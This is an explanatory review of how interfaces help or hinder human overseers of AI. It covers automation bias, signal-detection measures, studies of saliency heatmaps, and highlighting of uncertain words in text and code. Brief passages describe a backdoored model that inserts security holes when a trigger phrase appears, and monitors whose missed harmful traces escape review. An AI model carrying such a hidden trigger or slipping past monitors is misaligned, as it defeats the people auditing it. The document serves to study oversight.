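# How well monitoring and interpretability displays help people oversee AI models

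## What overseers do and how their checking fails

Human oversight of AI means that a person watches what an AI model produces or does and steps in when something is wrong. That person, the overseer, can reject an output, stop an action or escalate a case to someone else. An oversight interface is whatever overseers see and click while judging a model, such as a heatmap over an X-ray or an "approve" button. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as effective if it makes harm from the system less likely or less severe.

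By that standard, a person's presence alone proves little. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warned that just including a human is unlikely to stop a system from producing wrongful or harmful outcomes. Gaube and colleagues add that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm without the means to prevent it. Part of the difficulty is the interface, which affects whether an overseer notices a fault. Researchers studied that problem in cockpits and control rooms for decades before language models existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from that research.

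### Four overseer tasks

The most familiar task is judging an answer. In an example of real-time oversight from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist reads a report that an AI model drafted from a patient's scan and corrects its errors. The radiologist has both the finished report and the scan to check it against.

Approving an action is different because the overseer has to predict its consequences. Suppose a coding agent, a language model that can run commands on a computer, asks a programmer for permission to delete a folder. The programmer has a few seconds to decide and wants the job done. The command may be well formed, but the folder may hold the only copy of last month's data.

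Some overseers review only the cases that a monitor, usually another AI model, has flagged. At a company that runs hundreds of agents, for example, the monitor might read the agents' traces (the records of their reasoning, actions and tool results) overnight and flag forty as suspicious. In the morning, an analyst decides which to escalate and which to dismiss. The analyst does not see any harmful traces that the monitor missed.

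An auditor who looks for hidden faults does not know whether there are any. For example, a model awaiting release may have learned to write a security hole into code whenever a certain phrase appears in the request. The auditor may read thousands of outputs, or inspect the model's internals, without finding the trigger phrase. Such auditing is close to what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, which involves looking across many cases and leads to retraining or redesign.

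### The ironies of automation

Writing about process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that checking a machine can be harder than doing its job. Designers automate a process partly because they think human operators are unreliable, but they leave operators whatever they could not work out how to automate. This usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Skills fade without use, so the person who must take over in an emergency is out of practice. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has to intervene suddenly has no time to prepare this way.

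Drawing on vigilance experiments from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm can take over the watching, but someone still has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention either, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

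Bainbridge's more serious point is that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its work, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". If the computer takes more factors into account than a person can, and does so faster, the person cannot verify its decisions step by step and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

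The argument applies only partly to AI models. A reviewer who reads one answer after another has more to do than an operator watching a dial that rarely moves, and some outputs are far easier to check than to produce. For example, a programmer can run tests on a piece of code without being able to write it. The argument applies much more strongly to someone who watches a long stream of mostly harmless agent actions or judges work beyond their own expertise. For such cases, Bainbridge advised that the computer should use methods the operator can follow and work at a speed the operator can keep up with, even if this makes it less efficient. Builders of interpretability displays hope to avoid that loss of efficiency by leaving the model's method unchanged and adding a picture or description of it.

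### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's advice over contrary evidence or one's own checking. It leads to omission errors, in which the overseer misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, in which the overseer follows wrong advice without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

Aviation researchers established the idea of automation bias in simulators. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist directed pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a simulated fire. Three quarters of those pilots shut it down, compared with a quarter of pilots using a traditional checklist.

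A later experiment measured both kinds of error. This account follows Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*; Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the experiment in 1999. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights containing 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone, that called for a button press. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. The students knew that the aid could err and that the gauges were always right. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the instruments on the same screen contradicted them. Nearly a quarter followed all six.

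Skitka then tested some remedies on another 144 students. Neither kind of error changed when students had a second crew member, were told they must verify the aid's directives, or saw "Verify" printed beside each one. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 under ordinary training, but omission errors did not change. One plausible reason is that overseers have an occasion to check a wrong instruction but not a missing one.

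The participants were students doing a simple task while also using a joystick, so the exact rates will not transfer to a professional reading model outputs, but the bias itself seems to. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found the bias even when people had only one task, such as reading electrocardiograms. They also cite a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

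Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak and strong automation bias, which can lead to the same wrong decision. In the weak form, the overseer never consults the contrary evidence, while in the strong form the overseer sees it and defers to the system anyway. Interface designers need to know which is happening, because moving the evidence next to the answer may help a reviewer who never opened it but will do little for one who read it and assumed the model was right. A log of what reviewers open gives a rough indication, though they may open a panel without reading it.

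### Complacency, overtrust and alert fatigue

A complacent overseer pays too little attention, checking the system less than its error rate warrants. This typically happens after a long period of acceptable performance, when, as Bainbridge had already observed, operators no longer monitor a system effectively. An overseer can be complacent for months without doing harm if the model makes no mistakes in that time. Automation bias, by contrast, shows in a decision, when the overseer misses a problem or follows bad advice.

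*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, and defines overtrust as trust that exceeds what the system can do. In one of its examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Lee and See use the term "resolution" for how finely trust follows capability. A reviewer who has about the right amount of trust in a model overall may still overtrust it on rare questions if they trust it equally on common and rare ones.

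Researchers dispute how much of automation bias comes from overtrust. Parasuraman and Manzey, in a 2010 synthesis quoted by Jovchevski and colleagues, treated both complacency and automation bias as caused by overtrust. The simulator experiment does not fit this view well. Students followed the aid's wrong instructions even though they underrated it, estimating afterwards that it had announced about 81% of events when it had announced 94%. Their opinion of the aid did matter to some degree, since those who thought it gave more bad instructions made fewer commission errors. Skitka and colleagues preferred the explanation that people save effort by relying on an aid instead of looking for themselves. If they are right, a notice that "this model makes mistakes" could lower people's trust without getting them to check again.

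Alert fatigue is declining attention to alerts or prompts after many that needed no action. It can look like complacency because both end in a quick click, but the causes are nearly opposite. Complacent overseers relax because nothing seems to go wrong, whereas fatigued overseers have answered too many needless warnings and may trust the monitor very little. In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley described a related problem called disuse, in which operators neglect a useful system, commonly because it gives false alarms. They traced many of those false alarms to designers who had not considered how rare the real condition was. Fewer alerts should relieve fatigue, but a very quiet monitor could encourage complacency.

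People can also reject AI outputs too often. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake override it even where it demonstrably outperforms them. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones, so a measure of oversight has to count both kinds of mistake.

### Measuring an overseer with signal detection

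*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using signal detection theory to study how people detect inaccurate and unfair outputs. The theory's main use is to separate how well a person can tell two states of the world apart from how cautiously that person sets the threshold for responding, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes them. Plain accuracy combines the two.

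Imagine that every output leaves the overseer with some degree of suspicion. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap. The overseer says "wrong" whenever suspicion passes a threshold, the criterion. Two observed proportions are enough to estimate both quantities. The catch rate H is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of right outputs that the overseer rejects. Then

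sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of zero means that the overseer cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones. A high c means reluctance to say "wrong". The formulas assume that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both groups, which is a convenience and not a law.

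Take 100 outputs, of which 10 are wrong. With display A a reviewer rejects 4 of the wrong outputs and 2 of the right ones. H is 0.40 and F is 2/90, or 0.022, which gives a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about 1.1. With display B the reviewer rejects 7 of the wrong outputs and 20 of the right ones. H rises to 0.70 and F to 0.22, d′ falls to about 1.3, and c drops to about 0.1. Display B catches more errors because it makes the reviewer more suspicious, not more discerning. On the same assumptions, a reviewer with display A who simply became readier to reject could catch 7 errors at the price of about 10 right outputs instead of 20. (A real comparison would need many more than ten wrong outputs to establish a difference of this size.)

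Display B might still be the better choice if the reviewer's threshold will not move by other means. It catches three more errors and rejects eighteen more good outputs, so it pays if one missed error costs more than six needless rejections. Accuracy gives no hint of this trade:

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **10 wrong outputs** | A: 4; B: 7 | A: 6; B: 3 |
| **90 right outputs** | A: 2; B: 20 | A: 88; B: 70 |

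The correct judgements are in the top-left and bottom-right cells, and they total 92 for display A and 77 for display B. If a company replaced B with A, accuracy would rise by 15 points, but the catch rate would fall from 70% to 40%. Accuracy depends mostly on the bottom row because right outputs outnumber wrong ones nine to one. A reviewer who accepted everything without reading it would score 90, well above the reviewer with display B.

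The same thing happened in the flight simulator. Students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for students without it. All of the benefit came from the 88 events that the aid handled properly, on which students with it averaged 83.03 correct responses and students without it 71.85. Students with the aid did worse on the other twelve events, which cancelled more than half of that gain. Of the six events that the aid failed to announce, students with it noticed 59% and students without it 97%. (Skitka's discussion gives 65% for students with the aid, but they missed an average of 2.44 of the six, which leaves 59%.) Because those six events were such a small part of the total, a designer who looked only at overall performance would have seen an improvement.

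## Heatmaps over images

A saliency map is a heatmap that marks the parts of an input that most influenced a model's output, according to an attribution method (a procedure for dividing credit for the output among parts of the input). Developers lay these maps over photographs and medical scans so that overseers can check whether the model relied on sensible evidence. Whether the maps help overseers catch more errors depends heavily on what the overseers are trying to judge.

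### How Grad-CAM makes a map

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) described the method that researchers have since tested most often. It works on convolutional neural networks, image models that apply many small pattern detectors across the picture. Each detector produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that are high where its pattern appears. Grad-CAM normally uses the last layer of these detectors because they respond to complex patterns, such as parts of objects, and their feature maps still show where those patterns are.

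To explain the label "cat" on a photograph, the software goes through five steps:

1. It runs the photograph through the network and keeps the raw score for "cat", y, and the feature maps A₁, A₂ and so on.
2. For every cell of every feature map, it computes the gradient, which is how fast y would rise if the number in that cell rose slightly.
3. It averages the gradients over each feature map. The average is that map's weight, α.
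4. It multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results together cell by cell and sets negative totals to zero.
5. It stretches the resulting grid to the size of the photograph and colours it.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y / ∂Aₖ(i, j)

map = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ )

where Z is the number of cells in the grid and ReLU is the operation that turns negative numbers into zero.

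For example, a made-up network has a four-cell grid and two detectors. One detector responds to pointed ears, which count towards "cat", and the other responds to long snouts, which count against it.

| Cell | Ears (weight 0.5) | Snout (weight −0.4) | Weighted sum | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Top right | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 2 | −0.3 | 0 |

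Only the top right cell lights up. The bottom left cell is blank because it holds nothing relevant, and the top left because it holds evidence against the label, but a viewer cannot tell them apart. A real grid is only a little finer. In VGG-16, a network that Selvaraju and colleagues used, it is 14 cells by 14, so the smooth heatmap on the screen is stretched from 196 numbers.

### What a map leaves out

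A Grad-CAM map shows roughly where in an image the evidence for one label lay, but not which features the model used there. A bright patch on a dog's head could reflect the ears, the texture of the fur or the collar. The map also does not show whether the label is right, or even whether the model gives it a high probability. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that VGG-16 labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999 and gave the two animals almost none. The maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" still highlighted the cat and the dog. The researchers counted this as robustness, but it also means that an overseer can see a plausible map for a label that the model has almost ruled out.

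They found something similar with a model that answers questions about pictures. When the question was what colour a fire hydrant was, the heatmap looked reasonable for each of three answers: it covered the red lower part for "red", the yellow cap for "yellow" and the whole hydrant for "yellow and red".

Even the locations a heatmap highlights are approximate. Another way to find important regions is to cover patches of the image and measure how the model's score changes. Selvaraju and colleagues compared the two approaches on 2,510 images and found an average rank correlation of 0.254, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The two approaches agreed only loosely, though the rival methods they tried did worse.

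### Sixty-eight user studies

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies from 52 publications. Each study had to use maps that an attribution method had computed from a real deep neural network, not hand-drawn or simulated ones. The inputs had to be images such as photographs, X-rays or handwriting, not text, video or charts. Each study also had to measure performance, such as accuracy or time taken, against a comparison condition, so ratings of trust or clarity alone did not qualify. Müller did not screen studies for quality, and only 53% of those included reported a statistical analysis, while at least 62% relied on laypeople.

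Forty-seven of the studies compared showing people a heatmap with showing them no explanation. Of these, 26 (55%) found a benefit under at least one condition, 33 (70%) found a null result and 14 (30%) found a negative effect. The shares add up to more than 100% because one study could report all three under different conditions. They show how often each outcome occurred, not how large the effects were.

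The results are clearer when split by task. In 37 studies, people had to judge the AI, for instance by predicting its output or spotting a bias. In 27, they had to judge the image, for instance by naming the bird in it. Four studies included both kinds of task.

| Task | Effect of saliency maps |
|---|---|
| **About the AI** | |
| Detecting a bias or bug | Helped, more consistently than in any other task |
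| Learning how the AI tells similar classes apart when it succeeds | Helped in two studies |
| Understanding why the AI confuses similar classes | Did not help |
| **About the image** | |
| Classifying everyday objects | No convincing benefit |
| Classifying difficult or specialist images | Mostly no benefit, with some costs |
| Learning to recognise new categories, with maps as feedback | Helped in two studies |
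| Choosing a chess move | One kind of map helped and two did harm |

In tasks about the AI, heatmaps helped mostly when its prediction was wrong. Müller draws on work by Yang and colleagues to explain this. People assume that a picture they find easy is also easy for the model, and a heatmap that highlights the background of an easy picture gives them a reason to doubt that. When the model is right, the heatmap adds little because people already expected it to be right.

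In tasks about the image, maps helped only when the prediction was correct. A map directs a doctor to a real lesion if the model has found one, but if the model is mistaken, it directs the doctor to the wrong place or makes healthy tissue look suspicious. In Sayres et al. (2019), one of the studies in the review, maps improved medical experts' accuracy when a disease was present but also led them to diagnose disease in normal images.

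A less favorable explanation for the same pattern may be that heatmaps make people agree with the AI more often. Several studies in the review found that maps increased agreement without improving accuracy. Someone who agrees more often will do better when the AI is right and worse when it is wrong, whatever the map shows. In signal detection terms, this is a shift in criterion with no change in sensitivity.

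Accepting or rejecting a label falls between the two groups of tasks. Müller classed studies of it as tasks about the AI, but conceded that it has the same structure as classifying the image. In one of these studies, by Maehigashi and colleagues, well-placed and easily read maps led people to agree with both correct and incorrect predictions. The good results for bias detection are therefore weak grounds for adding a heatmap to an approval screen.

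### Predicting a classifier's mistakes

If saliency maps help people understand how a model works, people who see them should be able to predict its output for a new image. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* with 64 people who had a technical background. Each participant looked at 14 photographs and predicted whether a network would report a cat in half of them and a horse in the other half. Beside each photograph, participants saw 12 similar images with the network's outputs. Half the participants also saw saliency maps for those 12 images, but not for the photograph they were judging.

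Participants who saw the maps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.045) but amounts to less than one extra correct prediction across 14 photographs.

Participants did worse when the network had made an error. Across both groups, they were right 79.4% of the time when the network had correctly detected the animal, 46.9% when it had reported an animal that was not there and 36.7% when it had missed one. Random guessing would have given 50%. Participants expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%.

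In their conclusion, Alqaraawi and colleagues give slightly different scores for photographs that the network got wrong, 49.2% for false detections and 43.8% for misses, which appear to describe the participants with maps. If so, participants without maps must have scored about 45% and 30%, and the maps made almost no difference on photographs that the network got right. Nearly all the benefit would then have come from the network's errors, as expected from Müller's pattern for tasks about the AI, but scores on those errors would still not have exceeded chance. This is tentative, since the researchers warn that their design cannot support conclusions about separate kinds of outcome, partly because it included no photographs in which the network correctly reported nothing.

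The maps also changed what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought mattered to the network. Among those with maps, 83.9% of the features named were things a map can mark, such as legs or ears, compared with 54.6% among those without. People with maps mentioned background and colour less. A heatmap cannot mark overall brightness or contrast, so it may draw attention away from either one when it is causing the errors.

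### A convincing map beside a wrong label

When Selvaraju and colleagues used their heatmaps to examine VGG-16's mistakes, they reported that the mistakes "seem justifiable". An engineer looking for the cause of an error may welcome a map that makes it seem justifiable, but the same map could lead a reviewer to miss the error.

Suppose a reviewer who is not an expert on foxes is checking labels on wildlife photographs. The model has labelled a kit fox "red fox", and the heatmap highlights the animal's face and ears. The reviewer reads the label first, then checks whether the picture fits it. The highlighted area shows a narrow face with pointed ears, which red foxes do have. The grass and the caption in the corner are not highlighted, so the model seems to have used the right part of the picture. The reviewer concludes that the label is well supported and accepts it.

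The reviewer's observations were all correct, but they confirm only that the model found the fox. They don't help the reviewer tell which kind of fox it is, because the evidence for "kit fox" would also be in the face and ears, and the heatmap for that label would probably look much the same.

Studies in Müller's review support several of these steps. Ray and colleagues found that people tend to infer that an AI is correct when its map highlights informative areas. Colin and colleagues found that maps did not help people learn which of two similar fox species a model would choose, and Müller suspects that the maps looked almost identical for right and wrong predictions. Nguyen and colleagues found that maps made people worse at classifying very difficult images that had fooled the model.

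An easy safeguard is to compute a heatmap for the runner-up label as well. If the two heatmaps look alike, neither is a reason to prefer its label. A reviewer deciding between two species would probably gain more from reference photographs of both, since example-based explanations beat saliency maps in most of the comparisons Müller found.

### Clinicians with biased or wrong advice

In medicine the viewer is an expert, but the label is often hard to verify by eye. The largest test of heatmaps shown alongside bad AI advice is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), a randomised study of 457 hospital clinicians. The clinicians read short case descriptions, with chest X-rays, of patients in acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without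 AI they were 73.0% accurate. They then saw predictions from a standard model and from a deliberately biased one, and a randomly chosen half also saw heatmaps.

| Change in accuracy from 73.0%, in percentage points | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the lost accuracy (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The study therefore does not rule out a modest benefit, but even 7.2 points would be less than two thirds of the accuracy lost.

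Heatmaps should have helped here, because the model relied on the wrong part of the image. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps marked signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. Jabbour said that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". A doctor diagnosing a patient may not consider what highlighted ribs imply about the model, or may assume the heatmap is imprecise.

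A more recent review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), reached similar conclusions. It covered 51 studies, up to November 2025, in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Heatmaps and other attribution methods appeared in 37 of them, and Grad-CAM was still the most common method. Across all types of explanation, 24 of the 33 studies that measured clinicians' trust reported an increase. Only six studies explicitly tested safety, for example by deliberately including wrong predictions. Two of these found an improvement, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Both improvements came from designs meant to make clinicians deliberate, one by showing similar past cases and the other by presenting arguments for and against a diagnosis.

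The individual reader studies that Ud Din and colleagues describe help separate the effect of the heatmap from that of the AI. In one by Jin and colleagues (2024), 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap added. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes of mind it prompted were wrong. Rezaeian and colleagues (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of breast cancer predictions, from confidence scores to maps of the tumour's location. Accuracy fell below its level with the prediction alone, while trust did not change. Bergomi and colleagues (2025) found that ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, even on cases it had misclassified, but the study tested several explanation formats, not only heatmaps.

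A larger experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) collected 2,760 decisions about mammograms from 92 radiologists. Heatmaps did not reduce the radiologists' reliance on incorrect AI suggestions, whether shown alone or with a list of numerical attributes. The researchers designed these explanations by hand, so errors by a real attribution method cannot explain the result.

There is less evidence from working clinics, and it conflicts. Carlile and colleagues (2020) found that 45 emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses when they received AI predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps in cases of suspected COVID-19. Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that grading of narrowed neck arteries improved at three centres with a real-time AI system that included Grad-CAM, but the AI's grades may have contributed more to the improvement than its heatmaps did.

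### Maps as a debugging tool

Defenders of saliency maps can reply that the maps are better suited to helping developers find out what a model has learned than to helping people approve individual cases. In an early example, Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. It did well on held-out images from the same source but reached only 82% accuracy on a separate test. Grad-CAM maps concentrated on faces and hairstyles. The researchers then counted the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added images of female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on the separate test rose to 90%.

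The network had learned a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but has no real bearing on it. The researchers formed this hypothesis from the map, but the map alone did not prove it, so they checked it by counting and retraining.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined whether explanations reveal a misleading cue when nobody knows what to look for. They trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays after pasting a hospital tag onto every image from one age group. Other models learned to rely on a stripe or a blurred background. They repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

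When an image contained the tag, maps from the tag-reliant models marked it. But maps from normal models often marked it too, even though adding a tag rarely changed those models' predictions. The methods were also poor at revealing reliance on the blur, which has no distinct object for a map to highlight. Maps can mark a tag only on images that contain one, so an auditor who never thinks of tags may look through many maps without learning of the fault.

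Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how strongly they would recommend deploying a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Among people who were not warned about spurious cues, the median rating for a flawed model was 4 without explanations and 3 with saliency maps from SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. The median for a sound model was 4 in both cases. Warning people who had the maps changed neither median. The median for a flawed model fell to 2 only when people had both a warning and a different tool, which measures how much a model relies on a concept that the user names in advance.

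Müller counts this experiment as a benefit because the maps lowered ratings of the flawed model, but Adebayo and colleagues consider it a failure because people still did not reject the model. For someone deciding on a release, the stricter standard seems right, since a flawed model with a middling score may well be released. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a 2022 paper on scoring explanation methods, argues that some of these methods may be able to reveal unknown cues after all, but a person still has to notice the cue in the map.

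Müller's review partly supports the defenders. Heatmaps helped more consistently with detecting bias than with any other task, both in experiments and in interviews with professional developers. But the benefits in these studies were limited. Achtibat and colleagues found that Grad-CAM helped people report a model's reliance on an artefact, while people using another method, Integrated Gradients, did no better than chance. Maps were also better for confirming such reliance than for ruling it out. Balayn and colleagues observed that AI experts could settle on an apparent problem after a few examples and stop looking for others.

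The reply therefore holds for a developer who suspects a visible cue in a particular place, looks at many images and confirms the suspicion by other means. The most direct way to confirm it is to add the cue to images that lack it and count how often the prediction changes, as Adebayo and colleagues did to establish which of their models were flawed. A developer can run this test without a heatmap, although a heatmap may suggest which cue to try.

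A team that still wants heatmaps on a review screen can check whether reviewers accept more labels when the maps appear. If they accept more of both the right and the wrong labels, the maps are making them more trusting without helping them tell the two apart. The team can also replace some maps with distorted ones, as Chu and colleagues did when they asked people to estimate ages from photographs of faces. Accuracy in that study was no different with the distorted maps. If the team gets the same result, its reviewers are not using what the maps show.

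## Highlighted words in text and code

A reviewer can look up a highlighted date or test a highlighted line of code, but most people can't check a bright patch on an X-ray. Highlights in text could therefore help reviewers with little time focus on the words most likely to be wrong. Whether they do depends on what the colour means, and designers use similar colours for at least three things.

The colour most often marks tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model gave a low probability. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one, so a low probability means that the text could easily have continued another way. Researchers have also coloured the tokens that people are most likely to edit, as predicted from earlier users' edits. In other tools, a highlight links a phrase in the answer to the passage that supports it. Some tools instead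 colour the sentences for which an automated check found no support. The same yellow background can therefore be a warning in one tool and a sign of support in another.

### From probability to colour

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, describe a typical way to turn probabilities into colours. The software drops punctuation, groups the tokens that make up each word and averages the logarithms of their probabilities. The word's uncertainty is

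u = 1 − exp(mean log probability)

and a higher u gives a darker red background. If a model writes "uncertainty" in three pieces with probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, the logarithms are −0.69, −0.11 and −0.22. Their mean is −0.34, so u is 1 − 0.71, or 0.29. The first piece alone would have scored 0.5, so averaging can hide a hesitation inside a long word.

The designer then has to choose a threshold. Villavicencio and colleagues let users set it with a slider. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, used fixed cut-offs, with red for log probabilities below −1 (a probability of about 0.37) and pink for those between −1 and −0.5 (about 0.61). In a study of code, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, highlighted everything with a probability below 0.694.

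This made-up sentence shows how much the choice matters: "The bridge opened in 1932 and carries eight lanes today." The model gave "today" a probability of 0.20, "carries" 0.30, "opened" 0.45, "and" 0.55, "eight" 0.65, and every other word at least 0.85.

| Highlight words below | Highlighted words | Share of the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | carries, today | 2 of 10 |
| 0.61 | opened, and, carries, today | 4 of 10 |
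| 0.694 | opened, and, carries, eight, today | 5 of 10 |

The loosest threshold more than doubles the number of highlights, but four of the five mark phrasing. The number of lanes is highlighted last and the year is never highlighted, although these are the facts a reader would want to check.

### Unlikely code and code that needs editing

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether programmers do better when the tokens they are likely to edit are highlighted. Thirty programmers at a technology company each corrected three short Python programs written by Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, spending up to ten minutes on each. One program had no highlights, one had low-probability tokens highlighted, and one had tokens likely to be edited highlighted.

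To find the likely edits, the researchers had asked other programmers to correct the same programs, with six working on each. They highlighted any token that at least four of the six changed. They set the probability threshold so that both methods highlighted almost the same amount of code, 203 characters for likely edits and 205 for low probability.

| | No highlights | Low probability | Likely edits |
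|---|---|---|---|
| Average minutes per task | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Highlighted tokens that programmers changed | – | 26.1% | 64.7% |
| Same tokens changed by programmers who saw no highlights | – | 23.2% | 46.5% |

Programmers were significantly faster with likely edits highlighted than with low-probability tokens highlighted. They were also faster than without highlights, but that difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.066), and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The more informative results are in the last two rows, where highlighting likely edits added about 18 percentage points to the share of those tokens that programmers changed, whereas highlighting low-probability tokens added only three.

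The two methods differ because a token can be improbable without being wrong. A programmer can give a new variable dozens of reasonable names, so each name has a low probability. Probabilities are also low where a new loop, test or function begins, since many things could come next. One of the programs converted numbers to base 7 and wrongly added a "0" to every result. The low-probability highlights fell on correct words such as "class", "if" and "return", while the only token marked as a likely edit was the stray "0". In another program, Codex had used "end" as a keyword, though Python has no such keyword, and the low-probability highlights did not mark it.

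This was a best case for edit-based highlighting, because the predictions came from people who had corrected the same programs. A commercial tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected. It would also learn nothing about mistakes that programmers usually overlook, since those leave no edits.

### Words, reasoning steps and whole answers

Highlighting low-probability words did little for programmers, but it might make readers of ordinary text more careful. Villavicencio and colleagues tested this with 192 people who had no medical training. Each person answered eight hard medical questions with help from a language model whose answers were wrong half the time. Participants could open links in the model's answer or search the web before deciding.

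The researchers assigned 48 people to each of four displays. The first showed the answer alone, and the second coloured individual words using the formula above. The third, a relation-level display, split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, drew them as a diagram and gave each an uncertainty score. The fourth showed a single score for the whole answer.

| | No uncertainty shown | Words | Relations | Whole answer |
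|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | **73.0%** | 66.9% | 65.7% |
| Opened a link | 55.7% | no significant change | **31.8%** | no significant change |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | no significant change | **24.7%** | no significant change |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.16 | **3.96** | **4.09** |

Figures in bold differ significantly from those in the first column. Accuracy ranged from 61.7% to 65.7% and did not differ significantly between the displays. It was highest among people who saw no uncertainty.

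Highlighted words made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. In the study's model-based estimates, acceptance rose from 82.7% to 88.6% for right answers and from 51.7% to 57.3% for wrong ones. (A separate analysis in the same paper gives 47.2% and 58.3% for wrong answers.) On either set of figures, people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed about the same (d′ of about 1), while their bias toward accepting answers grew (the criterion rose from between 0.4 and 0.5 to about 0.7).

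People who saw the relation-level diagram did less outside checking than those without it, even though they agreed with the AI no more often and were less sure of their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that these participants treated the diagram itself as a check. If so, it was a poor substitute for outside checking, because the diagram's scores came from the same model that wrote the answer.

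The study compares three realistic designs, but it cannot show whether the level of detail caused these differences. The word scores came from token probabilities, the other scores came from asking the model how sure it was, and each display looked different. The questions were also so hard that even people who searched carefully often got them wrong, which left little room for any display to improve accuracy.

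### Highlighting against a disclaimer and an implicit answer

Bo and colleagues found that word highlights made people less willing to follow the AI, the opposite of the effect in the medical study. They asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from the American law school admission test and to estimate the contents of jars in two photographs. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice on the logic questions was wrong about half the time.

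A control group saw the plain advice. A second group saw it with uncertain words in red and pink, and a third saw it with a disclaimer reminding them to verify it. A fourth group saw only the reasoning, without the stated answer. The table covers logic questions on which the person's first answer differed from the advice.

| Logic questions | Followed correct advice | Declined wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
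| Plain advice | 66% | 44% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 62% |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 63% |

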